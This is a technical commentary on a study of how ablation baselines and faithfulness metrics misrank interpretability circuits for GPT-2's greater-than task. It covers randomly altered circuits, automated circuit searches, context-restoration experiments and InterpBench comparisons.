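They began with a version of the reference circuit that has 235 connections and made 180 altered copies. Each copy replaced 1, 12, 24, 47, 118 or 176 of these connections with the same number from elsewhere in the model, with 30 random copies for each number. All the circuits were the same size, so none had an advantage from keeping more of the model, and no search method had selected them.

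Each circuit then received two scores:

- **Faithfulness** is the negative KL divergence from the full model's output on 100 validation prompts. Geng and colleagues calculated it with resampled, mean and zero values outside the circuit.
- **Held-out accuracy** is the share of answers later than the start year on 100 different prompts. For this they always used resampled values.

They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with better faithfulness has lower accuracy. The 180 copies form 16,110 pairs, and each copy also forms a pair with the reference circuit:

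| Replacement | Pairs of copies misranked | Average accuracy lost | Reference pairs misranked | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 4.4% | 1.21 points | 1.7% | 0.33 points |
| Means | 6.2% | 1.09 points | 1.7% | 0.33 points |
| Zeros | 53.4% | 25.52 points | 55.6% | 26.15 points |

When activations are replaced with zeros, the circuit with the better KL score is the more accurate one less than half the time. Resampling and mean replacement rank circuits much better, and the pairs they misrank differ little in accuracy. Accuracy is measured over 300 runs (100 prompts with three replacement prompts each), so one run changes it by 0.33 percentage points. The three reference pairs misranked under resampling each differ by a single run.

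Some of these small misrankings are probably due to chance, since the two scores come from different prompts, but chance can't explain an average loss of 25 points. Ranking the circuits by accuracy on each set of prompts and counting the disagreements would show how many misrankings to expect by chance.

The results for each size of edit show where zeros fail:

| Connections replaced | Average accuracy | Misranked against the reference, resampling | Means | Zeros |
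|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.32% | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| 12 | 95.72% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| 24 | 93.39% | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 47 | 78.49% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| 118 | 55.73% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| 176 | 53.73% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The reference circuit's accuracy is 99.67%. When Geng and colleagues replaced half of its connections at random, accuracy fell to about 56% on average, yet 26 of the 30 damaged circuits had a better KL score than the original with zeros as the baseline.

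For the indirect-object circuit, the mean baseline misranked 33.9% of the reference pairs and the zero baseline only 3.9%, so zeros aren't the worst choice on every task. A researcher therefore can't use results from one circuit to pick a safe baseline for another.

### What the replacement prompts contain

"Resampling" could take replacement values from 01 prompts or from prompts with other start years. Geng and colleagues describe the source only as another prompt, which they call the donor, and say that they kept the greater-than prompts grouped by century. They don't indicate that donors are 01 prompts, so the donors are probably ordinary prompts with different start years. That would make the method close to random-year replacement, although the noun may change too.

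Their accuracy test is then easier to pass than the original one. In the original test, any information that leaks in from outside the circuit encodes the start year 01 and pushes the answer towards early years, which are usually wrong. With ordinary donors, about half of the leaked years are later than the true start year and push the answer towards valid years.

A circuit that output the year after the donor's start year, regardless of the clean prompt, would be right about half the time. The most heavily altered circuits averaged close to that, at 53.73%. The useful range of the accuracy score therefore runs from a little over 50% to 100%, and a loss of 25.5 points is more than half of that range.

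Accuracy, like probability difference, can increase when a circuit favours late years in general without comparing anything. A circuit that always answered 99 would score 100%. On most of their other tasks, Geng and colleagues check whether the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, which would detect this problem.

### Would another measure fix the ranking?

Geng and colleagues also ranked the same circuits by probability difference and by logit difference. Their logit difference uses averaged logits, so that measure has a precedent on greater-than after all. The table shows the share of the 16,110 pairs that each combination misranks, calculated from their counts:

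| Measure | Resampling | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Averaged-logit difference | 9.2% | 11.1% | 24.6% |
| Probability difference | 2.7% | 4.7% | 29.7% |

Probability difference works best with a resampling or mean baseline. This makes sense because it depends on the total probability of valid years, and accuracy depends on whether the answer is a valid year. Averaged logits do worst with these baselines, perhaps because they weight unlikely years as heavily as likely ones, but they misrank the fewest pairs with a zero baseline.

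The results under zeros suggest why KL divergence does so badly there. Zeros also remove whatever makes GPT-2 predict a two-digit year, and KL divergence may mostly measure how much of this general processing a circuit preserves. A copy could then improve its score by losing a connection that carries the start year and gaining one that helps the model predict a year at all.

If this is right, measures that depend less on other tokens should do better with the zero baseline. Averaged logits ignore other tokens, and probability difference depends on them only through the total probability left for years. The misranking rates follow that order, at 24.6%, 29.7% and 53.4%, as do the comparisons with the reference circuit, where 17, 33 and 100 of the 180 pairs are misranked. The measures also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Measuring how much probability each circuit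 leaves on two-digit years would test the explanation directly.

Even the best measure under zeros misranks about a quarter of the pairs, so changing the measure reduces the problem without removing it.

### Circuits from automated searches

Randomly altered circuits may be a poor guide to the ones researchers actually choose between. Geng and colleagues therefore ran four search methods 30 times each, with 100 prompts per run, and took a 235-connection circuit from every run. Three of the methods are EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC. The fourth, Edge-SP, is subnetwork probing applied to connections. The table shows the average held-out accuracy and the share of pairs from the same method that KL divergence misranks:

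| Method | Average accuracy | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, means | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 95.79% | 5.3% | 6.9% | 46.0% |
| EAP-IG | 99.70% | 23.0% | 38.6% | 34.5% |
| ACDC | 98.69% | 11.3% | 14.5% | 19.8% |
| Edge-SP | 99.79% | 16.8% | 18.4% | 37.2% |

EAP-IG and Edge-SP score slightly above the reference circuit's 99.67%, but by less than one run in 300. This accuracy test can hardly distinguish between good circuits on this task, so the scores can't show that either method found a better circuit than the original researchers did.

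The high misranking rates for EAP-IG should be read with the same caution. KL divergence misranks 23% of EAP-IG's pairs even under resampling, but nearly all EAP-IG circuits are close to perfect, so most of these mistakes must be between circuits of very similar quality. EAP has the lowest rate under resampling partly because its circuits vary more in quality, which makes them easier to rank.

The comparison between ACDC's circuits and the reference depends heavily on the choice of metric and baseline. All 30 ACDC circuits were less accurate than the reference, by about three runs in 300 on average. With KL divergence, the zero baseline misranked all 30 against the reference, while the resampling and mean baselines misranked none. With averaged logits, the resampling and mean baselines misranked all 30, and the zero baseline misranked none. With probability difference, no baseline misranked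 any of them.

The logit results could come from circuits overshooting GPT-2's own logit difference. Geng and colleagues treat a higher logit difference as always better, so a circuit that separates valid from invalid years more strongly than GPT-2 scores better than one that matches GPT-2. A normalised measure that penalises deviations from GPT-2 in both directions, such as unfaithfulness, would remove that advantage.

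### Restoring the circuit's surroundings

Geng and colleagues blame misranking on what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still run normally, but much of their input comes from the baseline. In the reference circuit, for example, MLP 10 receives the start year through the circuit's connections, and zeros or another prompt's activations from everywhere else. A circuit that does less of the model's normal computation may still score higher than another because these unusual inputs disrupt it less.

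To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs from the search results and restored some of the full model's normal activations on connections outside the circuits. They grouped these connections by receiving component, then tried ten random selections of groups at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. They counted a repair only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts.

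They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including all 12 from greater-than. Seven of those 12 had been misranked under the zero baseline, three under the resampling baseline and two under the mean baseline. For eight of the 12, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough to repair the pair.

The result of 96 out of 100 is weaker evidence for their explanation than it appears, because each pair had up to 50 chances and only one had to succeed. The greater-than pairs differed in accuracy by 0.67 to 3.67 points, so many were close to a tie, and almost any disturbance might reverse a close ranking. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. Putting another donor's activations on the same connections would show whether the model's *normal* activations matter or whether any change would do. Passing on both sets of prompts makes a fluke of a few prompts less likely, but it doesn't settle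 this question.

### Accuracy has a baseline too

Geng and colleagues use held-out accuracy to judge which circuit in each pair is better, and they always measure it with resampled activations. This favors resampling when they compare baselines. Part of the difference between 4.4% and 53.4% could arise because two tests that both use resampling agree more often than a test with resampling and a test with zeros. If they had measured accuracy with zeros outside the circuit, zeros might have looked much better.

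Accuracy fell as Geng and colleagues replaced more of the reference circuit, but that doesn't remove this concern. The original researchers found the circuit by swapping in activations from 01 prompts, which is a kind of resampling, so the circuit should do well in a similar test. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can give the model's answers without containing its mechanism.

Mean activations differ from resampled activations, but using them misranks only 6.2% of the pairs. A mismatch between the two tests is therefore not enough to cause the failure seen with zeros.

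The best evidence against zeros comes from ten small models with known mechanisms in a benchmark called InterpBench. The known mechanism serves as the reference, so a good score should rank it above an altered copy. In the pooled comparisons from all ten models, KL divergence ranked a less accurate copy above the known mechanism 2.8% of the time under resampling, 4.7% under means and 30.5% under zeros. The rate under zeros varied from 0% in one model to 77.2% in another. These models are much simpler than GPT-2, but the failure of zeros on greater-than is clearly not limited to a reference circuit that researchers found with 01.
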